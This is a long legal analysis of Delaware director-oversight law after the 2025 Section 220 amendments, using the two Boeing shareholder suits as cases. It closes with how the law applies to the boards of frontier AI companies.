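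*KT4* therefore gave companies a good reason to keep minutes, which usually protected their emails from inspection. But in 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders of the chipmaker Nvidia see officers' emails because they had made specific allegations that officers discussed the subject there, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. By contrast, a shareholder of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, received only formal board papers when he investigated its move from Delaware to Nevada. Morris James (2026) notes that the court applied the old law, under which informal materials were already "the exception and not the rule." Law360's *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight* reports that the Delaware Supreme Court later upheld the decision.

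### What the statute now allows

A shareholder must still make a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose. In *Moran v. Unation, Inc.*, Magistrate Wright (2025) explained that the amended statute also requires the demand to describe the purpose and the records sought "with reasonable particularity", and requires the records to be "specifically related" to the purpose. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can go to court.

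"Books and records" used to be an open-ended term. The law firm Reed Smith lists the nine categories that now define it:

- the certificate of incorporation
- the current bylaws
- three years of minutes from shareholder meetings, and of shareholders' written consents
- three years of communications to shareholders
- minutes of the board and its committees
- papers given to the board
- three years of annual financial statements
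- certain agreements with shareholders
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers

The three-year limits do not cover board minutes or board materials. This matters for oversight suits, which often concern events from long before the inspection demand. For example, Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in 2011, eight years before the second crash.

The category of board materials may be narrower than it looks. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, describes it as materials that directors received "in connection with" actions of the board or a committee. But shareholders in an oversight suit usually complain that the board took no action. On a strict reading, the statute would let them inspect materials that directors received for a vote but not a warning that directors received and ignored, which is the evidence they most need for a prong two claim.

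If certain formal records, such as board minutes, do not exist, the court may order the company to produce their "functional equivalent", but only to the extent "necessary and essential" to the shareholder's purpose. Wright does not list board materials among the records for which a shareholder can get a substitute.

To inspect any other records, such as an executive's emails, a shareholder must show a "compelling need". The shareholder must also offer "clear and convincing evidence" that those particular records are both necessary and essential for the stated purpose. The old law required the shareholder to show only that the records were more likely than not essential to that purpose.

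Companies may also require confidentiality and redact passages that do not specifically relate to the shareholder's purpose. Redaction could weaken a shareholder's argument that the board did not discuss a subject missing from its minutes. If Blue Bell had redacted everything unrelated to food safety, for example, Marchand would have had a harder time showing that the secretary normally recorded small matters.

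The amendment also codified the courts' practice of letting a company have its records treated as part of any later complaint. Vinson & Elkins lawyers writing on the Harvard Forum expect this to help directors in Caremark cases that depend on whether a reporting system existed. Richards, Layton & Finger (2025) describe the rule as applying to "any information included in the corporation's books and records", which could conceivably include board papers that the shareholder never received. A proposed amendment to the bill, summarized in LegiList's *HA 5 to SS 1 for SB 21* (2025), would have specified records "produced to that stockholder", but it failed in the House on March 25, 2025, the day the governor signed SB 21.

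### The first rulings

The new rules apply to demands made after February 17, 2025, and courts had little chance to interpret them until the end of that year. In *Trematerra v. The Affinity Project*, decided on December 8, a magistrate applied them to a demand from a shareholder who wanted to value their stake. *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) reports that the magistrate identified which listed records were enough for a valuation and which additional records the shareholder could have. The case had little to do with what directors knew, so it gives limited guidance on oversight suits.

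*Moran v. Unation*, decided two weeks later, is more useful. Robert Moran was the former chief executive of Unation, a company that helps people find events, and its largest outside shareholder. He alleged that the chairman had kept him "in the dark" about the company's finances while Moran was running it. Unation had also sold stock for $3 a share, half what Moran had paid. Moran asked for twelve categories of records to value his shares and investigate possible mismanagement. The chairman refused, and after Moran sued, no lawyer appeared for the company.

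Wright interpreted most of the new phrases fairly generously:

| Phrase in the statute | How Wright interpreted it |
|---|---|
| Reasonable particularity | The company can understand why the shareholder wants to inspect and what to look for |
| Functional equivalent | A document, alone or with others, from which a reasonable person would learn substantially the same things as from the missing record |
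| Compelling need | The records are "pivotal" to the purpose, and the shareholder cannot get the information from the listed records or elsewhere |
| Specific records | The request is precise, but the shareholder need not name each document |

He granted nearly all of Moran's requests. Because Unation lacked some financial statements, he ordered it to produce tax returns and ownership tables instead. He also ordered a fourth year of audited accounts, one more than the statute lists, because he found a compelling need for it.

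This outcome probably makes the new statute look easier for shareholders than it is. Because Unation defaulted, it could not dispute Moran's facts, and Wright treated them as true even when deciding whether the evidence was clear and convincing. A company with good lawyers would contest each category. Wright also worried that companies would deliberately ignore lawsuits if a default limited shareholders to core board records. His definitions should be more influential than the result, but a judge may disagree with them, since the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) reviews magistrates' reports afresh when a party objects.

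A contested demand was less successful in *Mendoza v. Distributed Creation*, which concerned a private company's acquisition. Sidley (2026), in a November survey of rulings under the amended statute, writes that the shareholder established two proper purposes but obtained little more than a table of the company's owners and a few board-level papers. The company had already given him financial statements voluntarily. The magistrate denied most of his other requests because the records would only have helped his analysis, and they had to be necessary and essential.

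In *Rutledge v. Clearway*, decided on February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21's provisions on conflicted deals but did not interpret the law's new inspection rules, which amended Section 220. *New Day, New Rules*, by Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, describes both parts of the law as "fully constitutional", but a footnote in the paper quotes the court's statement that the case did not involve the Section 220 amendments. Nobody had challenged those amendments, so they remain in force without a ruling on their constitutionality.

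The other decision, *Paramount Global v. State of Rhode Island*, came on March 25, 2026, and applied the old statute. Rhode Island's pension system suspected that Paramount's directors had skewed negotiations to sell the company. Some of its evidence came from news stories that relied on anonymous sources and appeared after it had demanded to inspect records. Shareholders are generally limited to evidence available when they made the demand (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules*, 2026), but the court voted 3–2 that the trial judge could consider the stories. Justice Traynor wrote for the majority, joined by Justices LeGrow and Griffiths (Reynolds, *Delaware Justices Divide Over Issue of Post Demand News Stories*, 2026).

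*Paramount* helps shareholders show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, but it does not widen the range of records they can get afterward. Wright still looked for a credible basis in *Moran* under the new statute. Skadden's *Hindsight Is 2020* (2026) emphasizes that the legislature wanted inspections to stay narrow and streamlined, so companies may well argue that judges should now be stricter about late evidence too. This dispute would hardly matter after an event like the 737 MAX crashes, because shareholders would have plenty of evidence before making a demand.

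### The Boeing records under the new statute

No court has applied the 2025 statute to the documents the pension funds obtained from Boeing. The table gives a prediction for the most important ones, based on the statute's categories and Wright's definitions.

| Boeing document | Could a shareholder get it before suing? |
|---|---|
| Board and committee minutes, 2011–2019 | Yes |
| Papers that directors received for the August 2011 vote on the 737 MAX | Yes |
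| Slide decks and risk reports that led to no vote, and the December 2018 agenda | Arguable |
| Muilenburg's messages to directors after the Lion Air crash | Arguable, but difficult |
| Notes or messages about the November 23 call | Arguable |
| Collins's email to Calhoun | Probably not |
| Engineers' and executives' internal emails | Probably not, with some exceptions |

Whether shareholders can inspect slide decks depends on how courts read the phrase about board actions. Suppose the Audit Committee heard a risk update that left out product safety, as it did in December 2018, and then moved on without voting. Boeing could argue that the slides were not connected with any action. A shareholder could reply that reviewing risks is what the committee met to do. Wright ordered Unation to produce board and committee meeting materials, but the company was not there to object. The strict reading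 would produce an odd result at Boeing. Any papers for the board's February 2019 decision to put off its own investigation of the 737 MAX would probably qualify, while papers from a meeting where nobody raised the idea might not.

Muilenburg sent his first known message about the crash to the directors on November 5, 2018. Since the board had not acted on the crash, a shareholder would probably have to prove a compelling need for the message. The shareholder would have a reasonably good argument, because the board held no formal meeting about the crash for weeks, so minutes could not show what the directors were hearing, and that information was pivotal to whether they ignored a warning. The shareholder would not have to know about the November 5 email, since under Wright's approach it should be precise enough to request the chief executive's messages to the board about Lion Air sent before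 the board's next meeting. But proving all this by clear and convincing evidence would be hard if the company disputed it.

The November 23 call would put Boeing's lawyers in an awkward position. The directors' lawyers, seeking credit for the call, described it as "a special Board meeting." If it was one, the minutes are missing, and a shareholder could ask for talking points, notes or follow-up emails as functional equivalents. If Boeing said it was only an informal call, no minutes would be missing and the shareholder could not request substitutes on that ground, but the directors would have a weaker claim to have met about the crash. The shareholder might get nothing either way, because a court cannot order a company to produce notes that nobody took.

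Collins's email would be much harder to obtain. He was proposing a meeting on quality to another director, not writing to the board, and a private message isn't a substitute for minutes. A shareholder might argue that the email was pivotal evidence of what directors knew, but would first have to persuade a court that messages between individual directors were necessary, without having seen any. Losing the email would weaken the shareholders' case but probably not defeat it, since Zurn's decision did not depend on it.

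The funds could probably still have pleaded their prong one claim under the new law. They would have had the minutes and probably the committee charters, since boards normally adopt charters by formal action. Those records would have shown that no committee was responsible for airplane safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. The prong two claim would have been weaker because it relied more on messages sent after the Lion Air crash. The funds would also have had much less evidence of what managers knew and did not pass on, apart from what investigators and reporters had made public.

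### What the new rules reward

With emails mostly unavailable, minutes matter more to both sides. Directors who questioned managers closely need the minutes to show it, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss will probably see little else. Shareholders will also have to build more of their case on gaps in the minutes. But the judge's inference from missing records in *Chou* applies only to records the company would have had to produce, so a shareholder who receives no emails about safety can no longer suggest that none existed.

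The Vinson & Elkins lawyers advise companies to keep detailed minutes, write them promptly and attach important board materials. They also recommend checking minutes against public statements, because an inconsistency could help a shareholder argue for more records. At Boeing, for example, no minutes supported what Calhoun told the press about grounding the fleet.

Informal conversation has become safer for directors, at least until a complaint survives a motion to dismiss and discovery begins. This has some benefit for oversight, because a director in Collins's position now has less reason to fear that a frank email will help start a lawsuit, a worry the Boeing directors' lawyers raised. But the same protection covers a director who wants to keep a warning out of the minutes, and a judge at the pleading stage is unlikely to see either director's messages.

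A board that kept no minutes to avoid leaving evidence would be making a mistake, because the company might then have to hand over informal documents as functional equivalents. The statute thus keeps part of the rule in *KT4*. A&O Shearman's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision* reports that Wright ordered functional equivalents in *Moran* where core records did not exist. Very thin minutes may be a better tactic, because a company whose minutes record only that the board "discussed safety" can answer that nothing is missing.

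The shareholder could respond that such minutes contain no useful information, so there is a compelling need for emails. Wright's definition supports that argument because it depends on whether the shareholder can get the information from the listed records, not merely on whether those records exist. But the shareholder would face a higher burden of proof than when seeking a functional equivalent. Unless judges accept the argument fairly readily, a company with uninformative minutes will be better protected than one with no minutes.

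### The case for the amendment and the case against it

Supporters of the amendment mainly point to the cost of inspections. Micheletti and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, write that inspection disputes often took months, especially when shareholders wanted emails and texts, and burdened the Court of Chancery with urgent cases. The Vinson & Elkins lawyers say that some inspections "almost mimicked full-blown discovery". The company pays for the search and review, so its other shareholders ultimately bear the expense, even if the search finds nothing. A fixed list of documents should also make disputes more predictable and discourage lawyers from searching emails in the hope of finding a claim.

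Boeing shows how large an inspection could become, but it is a less convincing example of waste, since the suit that followed brought the company a large settlement. Micheletti and colleagues give no figures for the cost of inspections. Companies caused some of the expense by fighting reasonable demands, as a Delaware judge found in the Gilead case.

The main objection is that shareholders must now prove that they need documents they have never seen. Wright quoted Strine's observation in *KT4* that the company "is likely to be the only participant" who knows which records are relevant. Prickett Jones, which represented the shareholders in *Paramount*, points out that shareholders usually have only public information when they prepare a demand, and says that SB 21 substantially narrowed what they can get. The firm makes its money from such suits, just as Skadden's lawyers make theirs partly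 from defending companies, but it describes the problem accurately.

Narrower inspections may also screen out fewer weak lawsuits. Delaware's courts had encouraged shareholders to inspect records first to find out whether a suit was worth bringing. Emails sometimes show that directors asked hard questions that the minutes left out, and a lawyer who sees those emails may decide not to sue. Companies can still hand them over voluntarily, but a company whose emails would embarrass its directors is unlikely to do so, even though its shareholders would have the most to learn from them.

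## The second Boeing suit: a full record and a dismissal (2024–2026)

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over airplane safety again in 2024. By then the board had several years of formal records on the subject, which helped the directors win.

### The door plug accident

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX was climbing away from Portland, Oregon, when a panel about five feet high blew out of its left side at nearly 15,000 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

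The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the cause to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, where Ed Pierson had urged managers to stop the production line in 2018. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reports that the airplane's body arrived from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems with defective rivets. In September 2023 workers opened the plug to reach the rivets, removing the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's rules required a "removal record" for a job like this, so that someone would put the parts back and an inspector would check them, but nobody made one. Someone closed the plug the next day without the bolts, during a shift when none of the specialists allowed to do the job were working. On later flights the plug crept upward by fractions of an inch until it came loose. Michigan Public (2025) reports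 that investigators never learned who had closed it.

The 2018 and 2019 crashes involved a design fault. This accident came from bad assembly work, which was what Pierson had complained about.

### A suit over ignored warnings

Three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma led the new suit. They first sued in federal court in Virginia. The judge let their claims about misleading disclosures proceed but dismissed the oversight claims because Delaware was a better place to hear them. In February 2025 the funds brought the oversight claims in Delaware against twenty-five current and former directors and officers.

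The funds had already inspected Boeing's records under the old version of Section 220. Mondaq reports that they dropped litigation over the inspection after conceding that Boeing had given them "more than enough information." The Court of Chancery later denied them discovery to improve their complaint, so they had to rely on the records they had inspected.

The funds brought a prong two claim, arguing that the board had received dozens of red flags about manufacturing and ignored them. They also accused the directors of approving production schedules that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. Boeing now had a safety committee and regular safety reports, so the funds did not claim that it lacked a reporting system, as the law firm Debevoise notes in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026).

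Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes a broader theory behind the case, under which a company should face stiffer liability if it fails again after promising reform. The theory has some appeal because directors who had been through two fatal crashes could hardly claim they didn't know safety mattered, but directors can know a risk is serious, try to manage it and still fail.

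Zurn had joined the Delaware Supreme Court by then, but she sat in the Court of Chancery by designation to decide this case. She applied the usual test of bad faith and dismissed the suit on August 13, 2026.

### Why the warnings were not red flags

The funds listed three years of routine reports to the board and its committees across 95 pages of their complaint, and told the court that the list was incomplete. In her opinion for the Delaware Court of Chancery, Zurn objected that their theory could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty." An honest reporting system at an airplane manufacturer will regularly produce bad news. If each piece of bad news were a red flag, directors would risk liability for doing what the law asks of them, and they could reduce that risk by receiving fewer reports.

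This argument explains why the funds could not win on the number of warnings alone, but a single warning might still have been a true red flag. Zurn therefore looked for a warning that Boeing was breaking the law or heading for serious harm, one so clear that ignoring it would imply conscious disregard of duty. She rejected the funds' examples for several reasons.

Managers had told the board that Boeing was hiring in the "Toughest Recruiting Environment in Decades" and that defective parts from suppliers needed repair. Zurn classed these as business risks, which directors have wide discretion to manage, rather than signs of illegal conduct. In a factory, the two kinds of warning can be hard to separate. The NTSB later listed the less experienced workforce and the absence of a removal record that Boeing's own rules required among the safeguard failures that led to the accident.

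**Removal records** were the subject closest to the accident. The board's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the FAA. The funds argued, based on a plea agreement that Boeing negotiated with prosecutors after the accident, that some of these concerned removal records. Zurn answered that the funds had not alleged that the directors knew what the notices were about.

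Factory workers stamp a manufacturing step to certify that it is complete, and some had been doing so incorrectly. Managers told directors in 2023 that the rate of violations had stayed "steady" since 2021 and that their remedies had not yet produced meaningful improvement. This was probably the funds' best evidence, because it showed that the board had been told of a persistent breach of manufacturing rules. Zurn emphasized the rest of the reports, which described an investigation of root causes, new training and simpler instructions. In her view, managers were working on the problem and the board did not have to step in.

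**Problems unrelated to the door plug.** The board also heard about debris left inside airplanes, unapproved parts, poor tool control, and alleged retaliation against employees who did delegated FAA work. A red flag must point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. The funds had not alleged that any of these problems contributed to the accident.

Maxwell Yim, Adam Cohen and their colleagues at the law firm Fried Frank think the ruling narrows directors' liability, a view they set out in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. They contrast the ruling with *Brewer v. Turner*, a 2025 case about Regions Bank, in which Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick accepted that several warnings could together form a red flag even if none did so alone. She also inferred bad faith from a year-and-a-half delay in ending illegal practices. Boeing's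 stamping problem lasted longer, but Regions' directors had allegedly chosen to delay so that the bank could replace the income it would lose, and the funds had no similar evidence against Boeing's board. That difference probably explains most of the contrast between the rulings, although Zurn took the warnings category by category and said little about their combined weight.

### The production schedule

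The funds' second theory relied on a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine safety laws to cut costs. Zurn found nothing comparable at Boeing. The funds had not claimed that the production targets were illegal, and their own complaint described Boeing delaying them.

Zurn described those delays as decisions by managers. In December 2022, for example, managers told the board that staffing, quality and suppliers threatened the 737 MAX schedule, and that they were moving the target of 38 airplanes a month from the end of 2022 to mid-2023. Zurn treated such delays as consistent with good-faith business judgment by the board, but she did not describe a vote by the directors to slow down for safety. According to the complaint, some of the delays occurred because Boeing could not keep to its schedule. Some accounts give the board more credit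 than the opinion supports. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, by Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, says that the board "had actually agreed to slow production" for the sake of quality and safety.

The court dismissed the claims against the officers and over executives' pay along with the main claim, because a board that did not face a substantial likelihood of liability could decide for itself whether to bring them. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who represented Boeing and the directors, write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the funds cannot file the same claims again. AirlineGeeks reported in *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout* that it was not immediately clear whether the funds could appeal.

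### The two records compared

| | First suit (crashes of 2018 and 2019) | Second suit (door plug, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | No committee had airplane safety in its charter | An Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, with the Audit Committee monitoring compliance with FAA rules |
| Reporting line | No rule required managers to report on airplane safety | The chief aerospace safety officer reported to the board, and managers gave the safety committee several standing reports |
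| Frequency | No regular discussion until April 2019 | Safety came up at every board meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Warnings received | Engineers' doubts about MCAS stayed below the board, which learned of the Lion Air crash but heard mostly reassurance | Many reports on staffing, suppliers, debris and stamping, but only general references to FAA notices |
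| Board action | An optional call 25 days after the Lion Air crash, then a decision to put off its own investigation | $100 million for Spirit in October 2023; after the accident, a committee meeting within a day and a factory inspection within two weeks |
| Outcome in court | The main claim survived a motion to dismiss and settled for $237.5 million, with no director found liable | Dismissed before trial |

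The clearest improvement is in how the board responded to an accident. After Lion Air, the first known message to directors came a week later, when the chief executive assured them that the airplane was safe. After the door plug accident, the new safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week, when it considered whether the first inspection findings pointed to wider production problems. It also planned for some of its members to join the factory inspection.

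Zurn described at length what managers told directors between accidents, but wrote much less about what the directors did, asked or demanded in response. The decision to put $100 million into Spirit, which built most of each 737 MAX, is the main example of the board itself acting on a manufacturing problem before the accident. On stamping, she relied on managers' actions, which were enough to defeat a claim of bad faith but don't show that any director pressed managers about why two years of remedies hadn't worked.

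The two outcomes also don't directly test whether better records protect directors. Boeing lost its first motion to dismiss mainly on prong one and won the second on prong two. The accidents differed greatly in scale, and Yim and colleagues count the minor injuries in the second accident among the facts that set that case apart. Both rulings came before trial, and Zurn called the second board "attentive to safety" based on the complaint and the documents behind it, without hearing a witness.

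Still, the second case weakens the argument for keeping bad news out of board minutes. Boeing's board papers included plenty of it, including an admission that the company's remedies for stamping violations weren't working. This did not hurt the directors, because the same papers described what managers were doing about the problems. Debevoise advises boards to record the diagnosis, the person responsible and the response along with each risk.

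The ruling on removal records suggests the opposite. The directors were safer because their reports mentioned FAA notices without explaining them. A report stating that workers kept removing parts without paperwork, despite repeated promises to the FAA, would have given the funds a much stronger claim. A cautious lawyer could therefore draw the unhelpful lesson that board reports should describe remedies in detail and violations in general terms. Shareholders could answer that directors who knowingly accept vague reports are disabling their own oversight, but would have to prove the directors did so in bad faith.

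### What investigators found in the factory

The board's records show what directors heard about the factory. Other investigators examined the factory itself, and their findings are considerably worse.

The NTSB found that Boeing's instructions for removing parts had caused compliance problems for at least ten years before the accident. Boeing substantively revised them eleven times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023 the instructions were involved in sixteen regulatory compliance issues, nine of which Boeing voluntarily disclosed to the FAA. Employees had also complained about the process through an internal reporting program called Speak Up. Boeing responded with quality alerts, workshops and training, and the FAA accepted each remedy, but workers kept removing parts without the required records.

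Boeing's senior leaders already knew about the problems with the instructions and on-the-job training, but the NTSB did not find that the directors knew. Before the 737 MAX crashes, important warnings had also reached management but not the board. That helped the shareholders in the first suit because it was evidence that the board had no reporting system. A similar gap in what the directors knew helped the directors in the second suit, where Boeing plainly had a system.

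The FAA's inspectors missed the pattern as well. In the year to September 2023, their audits at Renton recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which cited the instructions for removing parts. They usually found problems with tools, stray objects, departures from work instructions and poor training, much the same subjects that the board's reports covered. The directors may have relied on a view of the factory's risks that the regulator shared, which would make their ignorance easier to excuse but the reporting system less impressive.

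After the accident, the FAA audited Boeing and Spirit in early 2024 and alleged 97 violations. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) noted that the FAA also recorded 23 examples in that audit of employees failing to follow processes or lacking proficiency. The FAA stopped Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 airplanes a month until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control, a bigger change than any Delaware court had forced on Boeing's factories.

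Congress had ordered a separate expert review after the crashes, and the panel finished it in February 2024 after interviewing more than 250 people, mostly before the door plug accident. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. The panel concentrated on employees involved in certifying airplanes for the FAA, so its review is not a direct study of the Renton assembly line.

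Much of the panel's criticism concerned Boeing's safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards and controlling them before they cause an accident. The panel thought Boeing had written the system's documents to comply with the relevant standards, but that the average employee could not tell from them what to do. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure what they had learned. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus award for 2022. It took the figures from the board's published account of executive pay, so this is one of the few outside findings that concern the directors directly.

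The NTSB found much the same gap in Renton, where none of the production workers it interviewed could describe the safety management system. Most thought "safety culture" meant protecting people at work, which is also what safety had meant in Boeing's board papers before 2019. Some workers said they were comfortable raising concerns, while others feared reprisals.

### Real oversight or a good paper trail

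The more favorable reading is that pressure from the courts helped build real oversight. Directors with relevant experience met often, received unwelcome information and responded quickly to an accident. Boeing had also reorganized the unit that does delegated FAA work, and the expert panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, though not enough. Safety reforms take time to reach a large workforce, and workers left the bolts out of the Alaska airplane only about a year and a half after Zurn approved the settlement. A missed step by a few workers in a company with more than 150,000 employees does not prove that its board's oversight was a sham.

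The less favorable reading is that the reforms produced excellent documents but factory practice changed little. The stamping figures support this, as do the repeated failed attempts to fix problems with removal records and the workers who had never heard of the safety system. In a statement on the panel's report, the Senate Commerce Committee called for safety systems that work "not in name – but in reality."

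The evidence best supports a view between these two. Nothing in the opinion or the investigations suggests that the board's reports were just for show, and a company building a false record would be unlikely to have told directors that its remedies weren't working. But the reports seem to have recorded activity better than they tested whether it had any effect. The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about Boeing's managers and recommended that the company start evaluating whether its corrective actions work.

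It is much harder to say how far the first lawsuit caused any of this. Boeing's safety committee already existed two years before Zurn's first ruling, so the settlement could at most have strengthened it. The safety management system came from a 2015 agreement with the FAA, and many of the compliance reports came from a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, which required Boeing to improve its controls over manufacturing records. The crashes and the cost of grounding the fleet also gave directors ample reason to pay attention.

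Prosecutors and regulators had stronger tools than shareholders, but they didn't prevent the accident either. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. The judge who rejected the resulting plea deal said that the government had monitored Boeing for three years and that it was "not clear" what the company had done to breach the agreement.

None of these investigations compared Boeing with a manufacturer that had similar problems but no shareholder suit, which would have been useful. Direct evidence about Boeing's safety culture is also incomplete. The NTSB designed an employee survey and planned to send it in October 2024, but a seven-week strike intervened. The agency then canceled the survey because the answers would no longer have shown what the factory was like when workers left out the bolts.

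## Which frontier AI companies this law reaches (2023–2026)

Boeing is a Delaware company with listed shares, no controlling owner and a product that a federal agency must approve. No developer of the most capable AI models has all four features. The state of incorporation determines which law governs directors' duties, even if shareholders sue in another state, and ownership determines who can use that law. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

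| Company | State and form | Listed shares | Who controls the board | Board body closest to model safety | Who could demand records or sue on the company's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | No | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation, Microsoft, and other investors and employees with shares |
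| Anthropic | Delaware public benefit corporation | Yes, since November 2026 | A trust and the founders, who share control | The full board, with advice from the trust | Any shareholder, with limits on older events |
| Alphabet | Delaware corporation | Yes | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Audit and Compliance Committee | Any shareholder |
| Meta | Delaware corporation | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee | Any shareholder |
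| Microsoft | Washington corporation | Yes | No controlling shareholder | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Any shareholder, under Washington law |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Yes, through SpaceX | Elon Musk | SpaceX's full board | SpaceX shareholders, under Texas law |

At Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the committee closest to a safety committee also has many other duties. A broad charter like that was not enough to get the first Boeing suit dismissed. For Anthropic and SpaceX, the table lists the full board, which remains responsible for oversight even if it delegates the work to a committee.

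### Anthropic after its flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Outside investors can now ask for its board records but have little say over who sits on the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds another share that generally lets it elect a majority of the directors.

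That majority is less secure than it sounds. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders elect another three, and the founders can outvote everyone else in those elections. The trust helps nominate the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must approve that director's appointment or removal. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

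A derivative suit is therefore one of the few ways outside shareholders could pressure Anthropic's directors. They would have to show that at least four of the seven directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. The founders' voting power would not be enough by itself, because three directors owe their seats to the trust. They would probably need to show that most of the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

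Delaware's General Corporation Law also requires derivative plaintiffs to have held shares when the events they complain about took place. Someone who bought Anthropic stock on its first day of trading generally can't sue over what the board missed in 2025, though an employee or early investor who already held shares might be able to. Delaware judges have sometimes refused records requests from shareholders who wanted to investigate events from before they owned stock.

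### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the directors of such a company may pursue three interests together: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the form gives its board "legal latitude."

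This latitude mostly helps directors. Under the Delaware statute, directors satisfy their duties in balancing the three interests if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so extreme that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest does not act in bad faith merely by getting the balance wrong. The statute also gives members of the public harmed by the company no right to sue its directors.

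Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Two percent of that would be about $35 billion, so the $2 million threshold allows many more investors to sue. OpenAI is unlisted, so its investors need the full 2 percent.

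The ownership threshold probably doesn't apply to a Caremark claim, because that claim accuses directors of knowingly failing to monitor the company, however they meant to balance the three interests. A company could still argue that overseeing safety is part of that balancing. Delaware courts have had few chances to settle this, since few public benefit corporations are listed and, as Ortutay notes, those listed before Anthropic are much smaller.

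### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI Group PBC runs OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California included keeping the Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the Foundation. OpenAI also committed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not investors' returns, on safety and security questions. This second commitment would make it hard for directors to defend a weak safety decision as a reasonable trade-off with profit.

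The first commitment could complicate an inspection. A Section 220 demand to OpenAI Group covers the minutes of that company's board and committees, but the Foundation is a separate organization with no shareholders. If the Foundation's committee holds the fullest safety discussions, an investor might be unable to get the minutes unless OpenAI Group's directors also received them. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, are better placed to request them.

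OpenAI's history also suggests that a board's legal powers can be hard to use. In November 2023 its directors fired chief executive Sam Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker recounts. Delaware's oversight cases give directors a reason to insist on good information from managers, but the threat of a lawsuit may matter less to them than the reaction of employees and investors.

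### Microsoft and xAI

Washington law is fairly close to Delaware's. The state's supreme court adopted Delaware's approach to demand futility in *In re F5 Networks* (2009), and Washington judges often consult Delaware decisions on directors' duties. *Marchand* would therefore be persuasive but not binding authority in a suit against Microsoft's directors. As a shareholder in OpenAI, Microsoft could also make its own Section 220 demand, though its close business ties to OpenAI give it good reasons to ask privately.

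Texas is much less favorable to shareholders. Since 2025 its statute has presumed that directors of listed companies act in good faith. A plaintiff must plead specific facts showing fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act outside the company's powers. A claim that directors never set up a reporting system might not fit any of those categories. The statute also lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit, and it excludes most emails and texts from the records shareholders can inspect.

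SpaceX has gone further with a public offering framework that steers shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and arbitration and bars investor class actions, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Lawyers quoted in the article expect challenges to the framework. xAI's parent may also change, because SpaceX and Tesla have both formed committees to consider closer ties, including a possible merger, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*.

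Meta is still fighting a Delaware lawsuit by union pension funds and other shareholders over a plan for nonvoting shares, which they say would cement Zuckerberg's control (Law360, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). The court will hold a hearing in early January 2027 on whether to block the plan.

### Is model safety mission critical?

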